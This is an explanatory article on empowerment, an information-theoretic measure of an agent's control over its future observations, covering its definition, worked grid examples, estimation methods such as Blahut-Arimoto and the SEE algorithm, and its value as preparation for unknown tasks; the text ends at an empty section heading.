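# Empowerment as an objective for agents that do not yet know their goals

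## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence its own later observations. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005. Researchers have since proposed it as an objective for agents that must act before they learn their task.

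People often prefer one situation to another before they know what they will want to do in it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not compared the possible courses of their lives with and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues trace all these preferences to preparedness. For an artificial agent, preparedness means how well it can do on a task that it learns only after it has reached its present state. Empowerment is a proposed stand-in for preparedness that an agent could calculate without knowing the task. Whether it is a good stand-in is hard to judge, and judging it first requires an exact definition of empowerment.

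### The loop between agent and environment

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The full model, a Markov decision process, also contains a reward, which is a number that the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Designers normally specify the task through the reward.

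An agent that does not yet know its task has no reward to optimize. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with only states, actions and transition probabilities. Any objective for such an agent must be task-agnostic, meaning that its definition does not refer to any particular goal or reward.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state either. Its sensors give it a partial observation, such as its own position but not the contents of the next room. The loop then runs from the action, through the world, to the sensor, and then to the next action. Empowerment treats the part from action to sensor as a communication channel.

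### Information and channel capacity

In information theory, a sender puts a signal X into a channel and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. The entropy H(Y) measures the receiver's uncertainty about Y before it arrives: eight equally likely signals make three bits. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows what the sender sent. The difference between them is the mutual information:

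I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) p(y | x) log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of sent and received signals. Mutual information is the number of bits that one random quantity tells about another, on average. It depends on the channel, p(y | x), but also on the sender's habits, p(x). A sender who transmits the same symbol every time conveys nothing, even over a perfect line. Channel capacity takes the sender's habits out of the picture by assuming the best possible ones:

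C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the example of a channel that carries a 0 or a 1. If the channel makes no errors, its capacity is 1 bit. If it flips the symbol one time in four, its capacity drops by more than four fifths, to about 0.19 bits, even though the receiver still gets the right symbol three times out of four. Unreliable control therefore gives an agent much less empowerment than one might expect.

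Capacity also has a causal meaning that mutual information lacks. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, so it cannot distinguish influence from mere correlation. Capacity is calculated by maximising over the distribution of X, which assumes that someone can set X freely.

### The 2005 definition

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, put the agent at both ends of the channel. The agent sends by acting, and it receives through its own sensor. Write Aⁿ for a sequence of n actions beginning at time t, and Oₜ₊ₙ for the sensor reading once the sequence is over. Then n-step empowerment is

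E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Oₜ₊ₙ)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences of length n. The horizon n is the number of steps ahead for which the effects of actions count. Calculating E(s) for every possible starting state s gives a map of the world that shows which states have higher empowerment.

The three researchers wanted to avoid utility functions that a designer has to invent for each new system and task. They were also puzzled by how evolution could shape good behaviour for every situation, since it provides feedback mainly through death and populations are small, which seems like too little feedback. Their central hypothesis was that a local and universal utility function exists that helps individuals survive. "Local" means that an individual can evaluate it without a long history or global knowledge of the world. "Universal" means that the same definition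 applies to every species, whatever its body and surroundings.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for what more specific measures had in common. A bacterium surrounded by sugar can live longer and reach more places. A high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can do more things. Strategy in the board game Othello advanced when players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Each of these examples involves having options. But counting actions is not an adequate measure of options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity accounts for both. Their companion paper from the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, summarizes the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

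The biological claim remains a conjecture. Eight years later Salge and colleagues, including Polani, wrote that the work so far gave no conclusive argument that evolution produces empowerment-seeking organisms. The mathematical definition does not depend on that claim.

### A worked example on a grid

For example, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is at each step. A move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Its sensor reports its position. With a horizon of two steps, there are 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, which lead to 13 different cells from the centre but only 6 from a corner.

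Nothing in this world is random, so each action sequence leads to exactly one cell. Anyone who knows the sequence knows the outcome, which means that H(O | A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(O), the entropy of the final position. Entropy over k outcomes is largest when all k are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k. The agent can make them equally likely: pick one sequence for each reachable cell, and choose among those sequences with equal probability. In a deterministic world, then,

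E(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable states reachable from s)

The centre has log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits and the corner has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits.

The other 12 sequences from the centre add nothing, because they end in cells that the agent can already reach. For example, going left and then up ends in the same cell as going up and then left. The maximisation matters here too, because an agent that used all 25 sequences equally often would convey only 3.54 bits, since five of them (staying twice, and the four ways of going out and back) end where they began.

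The same count for other cells and horizons gives the following values.

| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

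All the differences in the table come from the walls. Klyubin and colleagues worked out that on an infinite grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps wherever it starts, so every cell has the same empowerment. In their 10 by 10 maze, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze.

Empowerment is zero when an agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives. Even an agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it perceives the same result whatever it does. Capdepuy describes another case, in which the next observation is random and independent of the action. Many futures are possible, but the agent cannot choose among them. Death can also be treated as a loss of all empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggested modelling a predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect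 once it has eaten the agent.

### Being in control and exerting control

Empowerment doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, because its definition takes a maximum over everything the agent might do. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell, its body. An agent at the centre of the grid has 3.70 bits of two-step empowerment even if it always walks left.

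Potential empowerment is the most information that an agent's behaviour could carry into the future from a given state. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular way of behaving does carry, so it depends on the behaviour as well as the state. Capdepuy drew this distinction in 2010, and current work uses these two terms for it. The agent that always walks left has zero effective empowerment, because an observer could predict its final position in advance.

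*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. Many trails lead down from the peak to different places, so a hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has high potential empowerment. If he instead picks a trail and walks down, he uses those options, and effective empowerment measures how well his choice of trail determines where he ends up. Maximising potential empowerment therefore sends the hiker up to the peak and keeps him there, while maximising effective empowerment sends him down, along a different route for each choice.

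Their formal version replaces action sequences with skills. A skill is one of a set of learned behaviours that lead to distinguishable outcomes, and a code z selects which one the agent carries out. For the hiker, each value of z would stand for a trail. With Z for the randomly drawn code, s₀ for the starting state and S₊ for a state that the agent visits later,

effective empowerment of π at s₀ = I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

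potential empowerment of s₀ = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

Here π is a policy that takes the code z as an extra input, so it represents the whole set of skills. Ji and colleagues choose the later moment at random instead of using a fixed n. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how distant that moment tends to be, and a γ close to 1 means a long horizon.

Any particular set of skills gives a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment, since the maximum cannot be smaller than any of the values it ranges over. Ji and colleagues use this bound in an algorithm that estimates how good a state is from learned skills. Research on skill learning mostly maximises effective empowerment, often from a fixed starting state, and some of it causes confusion by calling this quantity "empowerment". Without a qualifier, the word properly means potential empowerment, as it did in 2005.

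To calculate its empowerment, an agent finds the distribution over action sequences that achieves the maximum, but it does not then act according to that distribution. As Salge and colleagues explain, an agent that seeks empowerment works out how it could affect the world without actually doing so. On the 5 by 5 grid, it would walk to the centre and stop.

### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

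The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without observing what happens along the way. Closed-loop empowerment allows later actions to depend on those observations.

An agent's empowerment can depend heavily on whether it sees the current state before choosing an action. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp starts on or off, and the agent can then press a button once to switch it or leave it alone. If the agent has to choose before the toss, the lamp will end up on half the time whatever the agent chooses, so its empowerment over the lamp's final state is 0 bits. If the agent can look at the lamp first, it can determine whether the lamp ends up on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

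Feedback complicates the mathematics. When actions respond to observations, the two sequences are correlated partly because the world is influencing the agent, and ordinary mutual information would count that as well. Capdepuy's remedy was directed information, a quantity that James Massey had defined in 1990 for channels with feedback:

I(A → O) = Σ over t of I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

At each step, this counts only what the actions so far reveal about the current observation beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on a conservation law behind the formula, under which the total mutual information between actions and observations splits exactly into a part that flows from actions to observations and a part that flows the other way. The paper defines the agent's empowerment as the maximum of the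 first part. The second part measures how much observations shape the agent, which the paper calls plasticity.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version of empowerment that covers the whole path of states as well as the end point. It is never smaller than the 2005 quantity, because fixed plans are among the policies allowed and the end point is part of the path. In a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. All 25 two-step sequences from the centre of the grid trace different paths, so the value there rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits without any change in what the agent can do.

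In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring far more computation, and nearly all the early results are open-loop. Recent work has moved to the closed-loop form. Ji and colleagues prefer it because agents trained by reinforcement learning react to what they observe, so an open-loop figure understates what they can do. Open-loop and closed-loop values are not directly comparable.

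### Dependence on the horizon and the senses

A value of empowerment means little without its horizon, n. With n = 1, only walls right next to the agent matter, so an agent in the middle of a locked three-by-three room scores the same as one in an open field. A horizon that is too long can also hide differences between places. In the table above, an agent with eight steps can reach all 25 cells from anywhere, so every cell has 4.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

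Between these extremes, the horizon can change which state has the highest empowerment. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment for a grid divided in two by a wall with a narrow doorway. With a short horizon (γ = 0.5), the doorway and the middle of each half all had high values. With a longer one (γ = 0.95), the high values were concentrated around the doorway, from which the agent can quickly reach either side. Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on the value, however important it may later be.

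Empowerment depends just as much on the agent's senses. Klyubin and colleagues chose to count only differences that the agent itself can perceive. Someone who looks only at a page can't tell whether they turned it with their left hand or their right, but someone who also feels their hands can. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

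Their companion paper has a cleaner demonstration, with a box on an infinite grid. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the physical world and the agent's power to change it are the same.

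Klyubin and colleagues considered an animal that lives in complete darkness. If sensing uses resources, evolution guided by empowerment would tend to remove the animal's eyes, since they register no effects of its actions. But if the animal can produce a flash of light that its eyes can see, this kind of evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing is useful, because empowerment counts in full anything an agent can control and perceive.

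For this reason, researchers usually choose which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix, called a sensor, to select the components of the state that the agent seeks to control. Ji and colleagues tested agents in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and computed empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. Had they included health and hunger, an agent could have increased its empowerment by learning a skill that lowers its own health. The restriction is sensible, but it depends on the designers' judgement about what is worth controlling, and a universal utility was supposed to make such case-by-case choices unnecessary.

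## How empowerment is computed and maximised

An agent that seeks empowerment has two separate tasks. It has to measure a state's empowerment by searching over everything it could do from there, and it has to find a policy that leads to states with high empowerment. On the 5 by 5 grid, the first task produces the table of values and the second produces the walk to the centre.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues treat seeking as ordinary reinforcement learning, with the empowerment of each state as the reward for being there. The policy should maximise the expected value of

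Σ over t of γᵗ E(sₜ)

Maximising empowerment is a nested optimisation because each E(sₜ) is itself a maximum, which the agent has to compute for every state it might visit.

Greedy control is a simpler way to seek empowerment. For each available action, the agent averages the empowerment of the states that might come next, Σ p(s′ | s, a) E(s′), and takes the action with the highest average. Salge and colleagues point out that a greedy agent in a maze stops at the first local peak, because it can stay there indefinitely by doing nothing. A moving pendulum cannot stay where it is, and in their simulation its speed carried it through regions of lower empowerment until it came to rest upright. Seeking empowerment is therefore fairly routine once E(s) is known, and most research has gone into measuring it.

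### Exact calculation in small worlds

In a deterministic world, counting the reachable states is enough to compute empowerment. When actions have random results, the standard method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published in 1972. It starts from any distribution over actions and repeatedly moves probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome.

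Suppose an agent has two actions. Action 1 always produces outcome 0, while action 2 produces outcome 0 or 1 with equal chance.

1. Give both actions a probability of 0.5. Overall, outcome 0 then has probability 0.75 and outcome 1 has probability 0.25.
2. For each action, calculate how much its outcomes differ from the overall ones: d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [ p(o | a) / p(o) ]. For action 1 this is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For action 2 it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits.
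3. Average these values over the actions. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information when the agent uses both actions equally.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of action 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.464.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the information no longer rises noticeably.

| Updates | Probability of action 2 | d(action 1) | d(action 2) | Information |
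|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

When action 2 has a probability of 0.4, the two values of d are equal, so further updates change nothing, and the capacity is 0.322 bits. Action 2 gets the lower probability because half the time it has the same result as action 1. The agent still needs it, since action 1 alone would convey no information. Every action must start with a nonzero probability, because the updates multiply probabilities and cannot raise one from zero.

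*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in deterministic worlds, a single update from equal probabilities is enough to reach the maximum. The update divides each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that end in the same state. For the 25 two-step sequences from the centre of the grid, it raises the information from 3.54 bits to the maximum of 3.70 bits.

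### Large and continuous worlds

The algorithm needs a probability for every outcome of every action sequence. Mohamed and Rezende put its computational complexity at the order of Nᴷ × S² for N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps. Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues tested their agents, has 17 actions, so there are about 10¹²³ sequences of 100 steps. The number of states also grows exponentially, because each movable object multiplies it. If the agent sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images. The algorithm is still useful for small problems, but it also requires the transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have.

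In a continuous world, an agent that can choose any real number as its action and read it back without error can store unlimited information in the digits, so its empowerment is infinite. A meaningful value requires some noise or a limited resolution. The crudest remedy is to sort continuous values into bins, but the result then depends on where the bin edges fall. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line while its position is rounded to whole numbers. It appears to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

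*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) replaced the bins with random sampling. The agent learned a model of its world from experience, and the program sampled outcomes from that model to approximate d(a) in the Blahut-Arimoto updates. The method did not need known transition probabilities, but the program still listed every action sequence. Salge and colleagues considered the method too slow for robots.

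A faster method assumes that the world responds to small actions in a roughly linear way and that the noise is Gaussian. The channel then splits into independent directions. If the agent's actions produce a variance P in one direction and the noise there has variance N, that direction carries

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits

The agent has limited power to divide among the directions. The best division, called water-filling, gives power to the cleanest direction until the next one offers an equal return, then to both, and so on. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the classical controller built on this calculation, which repeatedly estimates the capacity at the current state and acts in the direction that increases it fastest. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses the same Gaussian calculation.

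The drawback is the linear assumption, which blurs options that appear abruptly, such as a box that the agent can push once it touches it. The calculation also varies only the spread of the agent's actions around an average of zero, so it measures control close to the path that the world would follow if the agent did nothing. LatentGCE, published by Ruihan Zhao and colleagues in 2020, trains a neural network to re-describe states and actions so that the linear assumption fits better. According to Ji and colleagues, it works only if the training data cover enough of the action sequences available in highly empowered regions, which becomes harder as worlds grow.

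### A lower bound from guessing the action

Mohamed and Rezende avoided both the list of sequences and the model of the world. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can calculate it from the uncertainty about the action instead of the uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Here A is the action or action sequence and S′ is the resulting state. The agent knows H(A | s), because it chose the distribution of its own actions. The other term depends on p(a | s′, s), the true probability that action a led to s′, which it does not know. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network, the decoder, to approximate this probability. If q(a | s′, s) is the decoder's output, then

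I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S′, s) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's output. It measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower bound:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S′, s)

If a decoder can recover the action from the outcome, the outcome must contain information about the action. A decoder that guesses badly gives a low bound, but that bound cannot exceed the true value.

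In the two-action example with equal use of both actions, H(A) is 1 bit. Outcome 1 means the action was certainly action 2, while outcome 0 means it was action 1 with probability 2/3. A decoder with these probabilities gives a lower bound equal to the full 0.311 bits. The bound falls to 0.25 bits if the decoder gives each action a probability of one half after outcome 0. It falls to 0.09 bits if the decoder is 90% confident of action 1 after outcome 0, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes.

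Even with the perfect decoder, the estimate falls short of the capacity of 0.322 bits, because the agent uses its actions equally often instead of in the best proportions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, separates two reasons the estimate can be too low, an inaccurate decoder and behaviour that does not make full use of the channel.

Training reduces the two errors in turn. The decoder is first trained as a classifier on recorded starting states, actions and outcomes. The distribution over actions then shifts towards actions that the decoder can identify correctly. With a perfect decoder and no extra constraint, this shift is exactly the Blahut-Arimoto update. Training uses samples from experience, so it doesn't require the transition probabilities. Belikov adds that guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the future, because a change of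 state has few possible causes while a state has many possible successors.

Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in worlds of at most 400 states, where they could also calculate empowerment exactly. With a horizon of five steps and only pixel images as input, their estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between the two was 1.00, so the estimates ranked the cells correctly. To choose actions, Mohamed and Rezende gave the estimates to a separate planner as the values of the states. The comparison does not cover larger worlds, where an agent could avoid a state with many options because its decoder is poor there.

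### Why learning skills is not seeking empowerment

Skill discovery uses the same bound, with a skill code z in place of the action sequence. At the start of an episode the program draws a code at random, and the agent follows the policy π(a | s, z) for that code. A classifier then tries to identify the code from the states that the agent reaches. For each later state s₊ the agent receives the reward

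log₂ q(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits for identifying the skill correctly with certainty and zero for a guess at chance level. The average reward is a lower bound on I(Z; S₊ | s₀), the effective empowerment of the skills. The agent can raise this average only by making the skills lead to recognisably different states.

This objective does not reward the agent for starting in a better state. Training usually starts every episode from the same or nearly the same state, and the agent learns to maximise the objective from there. If the hiker always starts in the same gully, skill discovery will teach him the routes out of the gully, even if more trails lead down from the peak. The learned skills can also end in states with low empowerment. On the 5 by 5 grid, four skills that each run to a different corner are perfectly distinguishable and earn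 the full 2 bits, but the corners have the lowest two-step empowerment on the grid.

Learned skills are still useful for measuring empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe a set of skills as a probe of the state it starts from. Seeking empowerment then requires probes at many states and another policy that moves the agent towards the states where measured empowerment is highest.

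### Skills Estimate Empowerment

*Scaling Empowered Agents*, from October 2026, turns this idea into an algorithm called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies together. The skill policy carries out skills, and SEE estimates empowerment from the information they convey. The potential policy moves to states where that estimate is high.

Each training episode has two stages. The potential policy acts first, for 100 steps in the published experiments, and the program records the state s₀ it reaches. The program then draws a skill code z at random from the surface of a sphere, and the skill policy acts for the rest of the episode with z and s₀ held fixed. The agent therefore practises its skills starting from the states the potential policy reaches.

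To train the classifier, the program pairs a starting state with a later state from the same episode. It draws the gap between them from a geometric distribution, under which a gap of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 the average gap is 100 steps, so the classifier learns from distant consequences as well as immediate ones. Training is contrastive: the classifier receives the true code along with codes from other examples, and it has to give the true one the highest score. The score is

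f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / τ

where φ is a neural network that turns a state into a list of numbers and τ is a constant. A skill scores well if it moves the agent in direction z in the space that φ defines.

The skill policy's reward at each step is the score of its true code minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over 1,024 codes, the true one included. This approximates the reward in the previous section, and it cannot exceed log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the discounted average of these future rewards. Write V(s₀, z) for its prediction at the start of skill z. Then, if the classifier and critic are accurate,

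average of V(s₀, z) over z ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ E(s₀)

The program can calculate the left side for any state without carrying out the skills. SEE draws eight codes, averages the critic's predictions for them at the current state, and gives the result to the potential policy as its reward. Standard reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise this reward.

Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between refitting the classifier and improving the skill policy never lowers the information the skills convey from a given starting state. The proof assumes a perfect classifier, which they acknowledge does not hold for neural networks. Their program also departs from the theory to make training work. In the continuous worlds, it relabels old experience with skill codes that fit it better, which speeds up learning but introduces bias and makes some skills merge.

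Ji and colleagues compared SEE with LatentGCE and with Mohamed and Rezende's method in three continuous tasks. In two, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", moved in an arena with a ball, and in the third a gripper moved three cubes. Only SEE reliably reached the places where empowerment should be high: the centre of the arena, the ball and the cubes. Full code for the older methods was not public, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. In a simpler test with a pendulum and a ball in a box, their version of LatentGCE found the correct high-empowerment states, but their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method did not. The results are good evidence for SEE, but weaker evidence about how well the older methods could do with more tuning.

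### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Ji and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SEE one at a time. In one version, the potential policy and the skill policy trained in separate episodes that began from the same state. The agent still learned good skills, but its potential policy no longer reached the centre of the arena and did not consistently reach the cubes. The critic had to estimate the value of skills in places where the agent had never practised them.

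Another test concerned the starting state. Empowerment is the information that skills convey *given* the starting state, so the classifier should train on skills launched afresh from that state. In the continuous tasks, SEE's standard version takes pairs of states from anywhere along a trajectory instead. By then the earlier state may already reveal which skill is under way, and the measured information includes that clue:

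I(Z; S₀, S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊ | S₀)

Only the last term is empowerment. Belikov warns of a similar error in contrastive methods that compare the true future with futures from other starting states. These methods can reward an agent for being somewhere with a predictable future, whatever it does. In Crafter, the version that follows the definition worked best, and the looser version made the empowerment estimates collapse. In the ant task with all 42 variables, the looser version succeeded where the strict one failed, because its more varied training examples kept the classifier from overfitting.

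The exact form of the reward also mattered in Crafter. Leaving out the averaged term encourages exploration, so SEE omits it for the first 30% of training and then phases it in. The agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 milestones per episode with this schedule, and far fewer when the term was present throughout. It did best, reaching more than 9, when the term was left out entirely, but its values were then no longer lower bounds on empowerment. Some of SEE's success in the game may therefore come from exploration.

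### Information without control

The most serious failure comes from the definition of mutual information, which depends on whether outcomes are distinguishable but not on how far apart they are. A robot conveys 10 bits to a perfect sensor by holding a finger in one of 1,024 positions a thousandth of a millimetre apart, but only 2 bits by walking to one of four corners. Ji and colleagues prove that in some continuous worlds any number of perfectly distinguishable skills can all end within an arbitrarily small distance of one another, so mutual information can grow without limit while the agent changes almost nothing.

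SEE's training can cause this problem. The classifier learns to detect minute differences, the skill policy earns reward by producing them, and the estimate rises while the robot barely moves. To prevent this, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states given to the classifier in the continuous tasks. In the Gaussian formula above, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a movement with a spread of 0.005 carries less than 0.01 bits, while a movement with a spread of 5 still carries 6.6 bits. The designers have to choose the amount of noise, which determines how large a difference must be to count.

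The version of SEE that failed in the full ant task had the same noise as the standard one, so noise was not enough on its own. Another version with the same noise used a more flexible classifier, which scored pairs of states without taking the difference φ(s₊) − φ(s₀). In the full ant task, its empowerment estimate was higher than standard SEE's, but it behaved worse. In the task where only the ball's position counted, its skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under standard SEE.

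A rising empowerment estimate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is gaining control. Ji and colleagues also judged their agents by outside measures, such as the distance to the ball or the number of milestones reached. They could do this because they already knew roughly which states ought to be empowering. Designers would not have this check in an unfamiliar world.

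## Does empowerment prepare an agent for an unknown task?

Researchers who judge an empowerment algorithm by whether its agent reaches the centre of an arena assume that the centre is a good place to wait for a task. In 2013, Salge and colleagues stated this assumption in general form as the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. It holds that empowerment gives an agent a motivation that needs no task and produces behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour".

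Support at that time came from demonstrations in which agents that maximised empowerment found the middle of mazes, swung pendulums upright and rode simulated bicycles, all without a reward. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a human observer would also assume by default that the goal is to be upright. Salge and colleagues acknowledged that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a desired state that has low empowerment.

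Preparedness asks for less than this. The agent does not have to guess the goal, only to be well placed to achieve it once someone names it. The argument that empowerment provides preparedness has four premises:

1. Success at the later task depends on the agent's control over outcomes.
2. Channel capacity measures that control.
3. The sensors and horizon in the calculation cover the outcomes that the later task will reward.
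4. Reaching and keeping a state of high capacity costs little compared with what the agent gains from it.

Salge and colleagues left open the question of when maximising empowerment helps with a task specified later. The hypothesis can fail if any of its four premises is false.

### Control and knowledge

Many tasks reward an agent for the state it brings about, and an agent that cannot influence its state can succeed at them only by luck. Control matters less when the task is to observe and report, as it is for a weather station, which mainly needs good instruments. Control is also of little use to an agent that is unaware of it.

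Salge and colleagues distinguish empowerment from curiosity. Empowerment identifies good states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions. If an agent has high empowerment in one familiar part of an otherwise unknown world, the objective gives it no reason to explore. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that an agent seeking empowerment will discover the relations most likely to be useful for a wide range of future goals, and that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment.

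The disagreement is partly about which model of the world is used to calculate empowerment. If the calculation uses the true transition probabilities, a state's empowerment stays the same however much the agent learns. If it uses the agent's own model, uncertainty acts like noise and lowers the estimate, so learning can raise it. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that an agent that took this effect into account might explore to raise its estimated empowerment. The 2005 definition rewards having options but not learning about them, so that learning has to come from some other mechanism.

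### The spread of reachable futures

Whether channel capacity measures useful control is a mathematical question, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* goes furthest towards answering it. Ji and colleagues first prove that the potential empowerment of a state is the "information radius" of the futures that the agent can bring about from there:

E(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of KL(p ‖ q)

Here P(s₀) is the set of all distributions over future states that the agent's policies can produce from s₀, and q is a single forecast of the agent's future state. Suppose someone must choose q without knowing the agent's policy. For each q, some policy makes the forecast error largest. Empowerment is this largest error when q is chosen to make it as small as possible.

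For two steps from the centre of the 5 by 5 grid, the same formula gives the familiar value of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. The best forecast gives each of the 13 reachable cells a probability of 1/13, so a policy that heads for one particular cell differs from the forecast by 3.70 bits. Any other forecast would give at least one cell a probability below 1/13, and a policy that headed for that cell would differ from that forecast by more than 3.70 bits.

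Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as time saved. Suppose the agent wants to end up in one particular cell and restarts from the centre whenever it ends up elsewhere. It needs 13 attempts on average if it picks one of its 13 skills at random each time, but only one if it uses the right skill. The logarithm of the ratio is again 3.70 bits. This is close to the ordinary meaning of preparedness, since a prepared agent gains a lot from finding out what it has to do.

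Earlier work had found only a correlation between empowerment and closeness centrality, a measure of how near a state is to all the others. Salge and colleagues describe how Tom Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found this correlation in random networks and in a grid with a box that the agent could push. In the grid, it broke down where the box was beyond the agent's horizon. The new theorem has no such exceptions, but it still depends on the horizon because it defines the centre using only the futures included in the calculation.

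One of Ji and colleagues' examples resembles the corkscrew. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 by 5 grid with internal walls. At the top of the hallway is a key, which the agent can pick up or put down there, and the agent can enter some cells only while carrying it. The agent that maximises potential empowerment fetches the key, walks back to the middle of the grid and stays there. It gets no reward for having the key, which is valuable only because it makes more futures reachable. An agent that might later have to go to a locked cell should do exactly this. But the example favours empowerment, because carrying the key doesn't rule out anything else the agent might need.

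### A guaranteed return

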